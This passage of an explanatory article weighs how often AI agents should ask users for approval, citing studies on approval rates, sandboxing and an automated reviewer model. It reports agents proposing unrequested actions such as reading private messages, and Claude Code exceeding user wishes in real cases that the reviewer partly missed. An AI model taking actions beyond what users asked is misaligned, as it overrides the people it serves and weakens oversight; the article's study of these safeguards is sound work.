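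The simulation's assumed 75% is close to the 76% of harmful requests that people refused with the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, but far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. With ordinary prompts, human review would probably reduce harm much less than the simulation suggests.

### Fewer requests or more

The argument for asking users for approval less often is that prompts take time and attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had approved all actions in advance, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do.

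Approval screens that state the consequence of an action also take longer to read. At Hossain and colleagues' median times, 100 requests would take about 55 minutes with the consequence stated and 27 minutes with a short description. A company that wants people to read the fuller version has to send them fewer requests. It can do this by letting an agent act freely inside a sandbox, which reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%, according to an Anthropic figure cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The sandbox must be set up correctly, because nobody reviews what happens inside it.

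The case for asking users for approval more often is that they can't refuse an action they never see. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides some evidence for this. In the preregistered study, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

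| Who decided | Requests per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked | All unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the person | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Rules the person had set, with the option to be asked | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The model removed eight routine requests and let all seven unrequested actions through for review, yet people who saw only the remaining requests were no more careful. This counts against the idea that reducing the number of prompts is enough to make people pay attention. But every group saw the same short descriptions, so the study doesn't test whether fewer requests with better information would help. Eighteen actions are also too few to show what happens after hours of prompts.

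Some of the unrequested actions may have been welcome. Among people who were asked every time, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 35% approved reading private messages. The comparison with the third group is also imperfect, because its members were asked only about the categories they had chosen to be asked about.

On balance, the evidence favours asking people for approval less often and giving them better information when they are asked, provided that a dependable mechanism decides the rest. Anthropic's alternative is an automated reviewer, a model that blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test where people blocked 13.6%. But in the March evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the misses, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. Anthropic says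 that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review on high-stakes systems.

A firm rule can also remove requests, but people are reluctant to set one. In Yan's study, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. For private data, "never" would have blocked both unrequested actions without affecting the task, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules based on repeated decisions. If an employee keeps approving messages to one supplier, the software could offer to allow them all and keep asking about new recipients.
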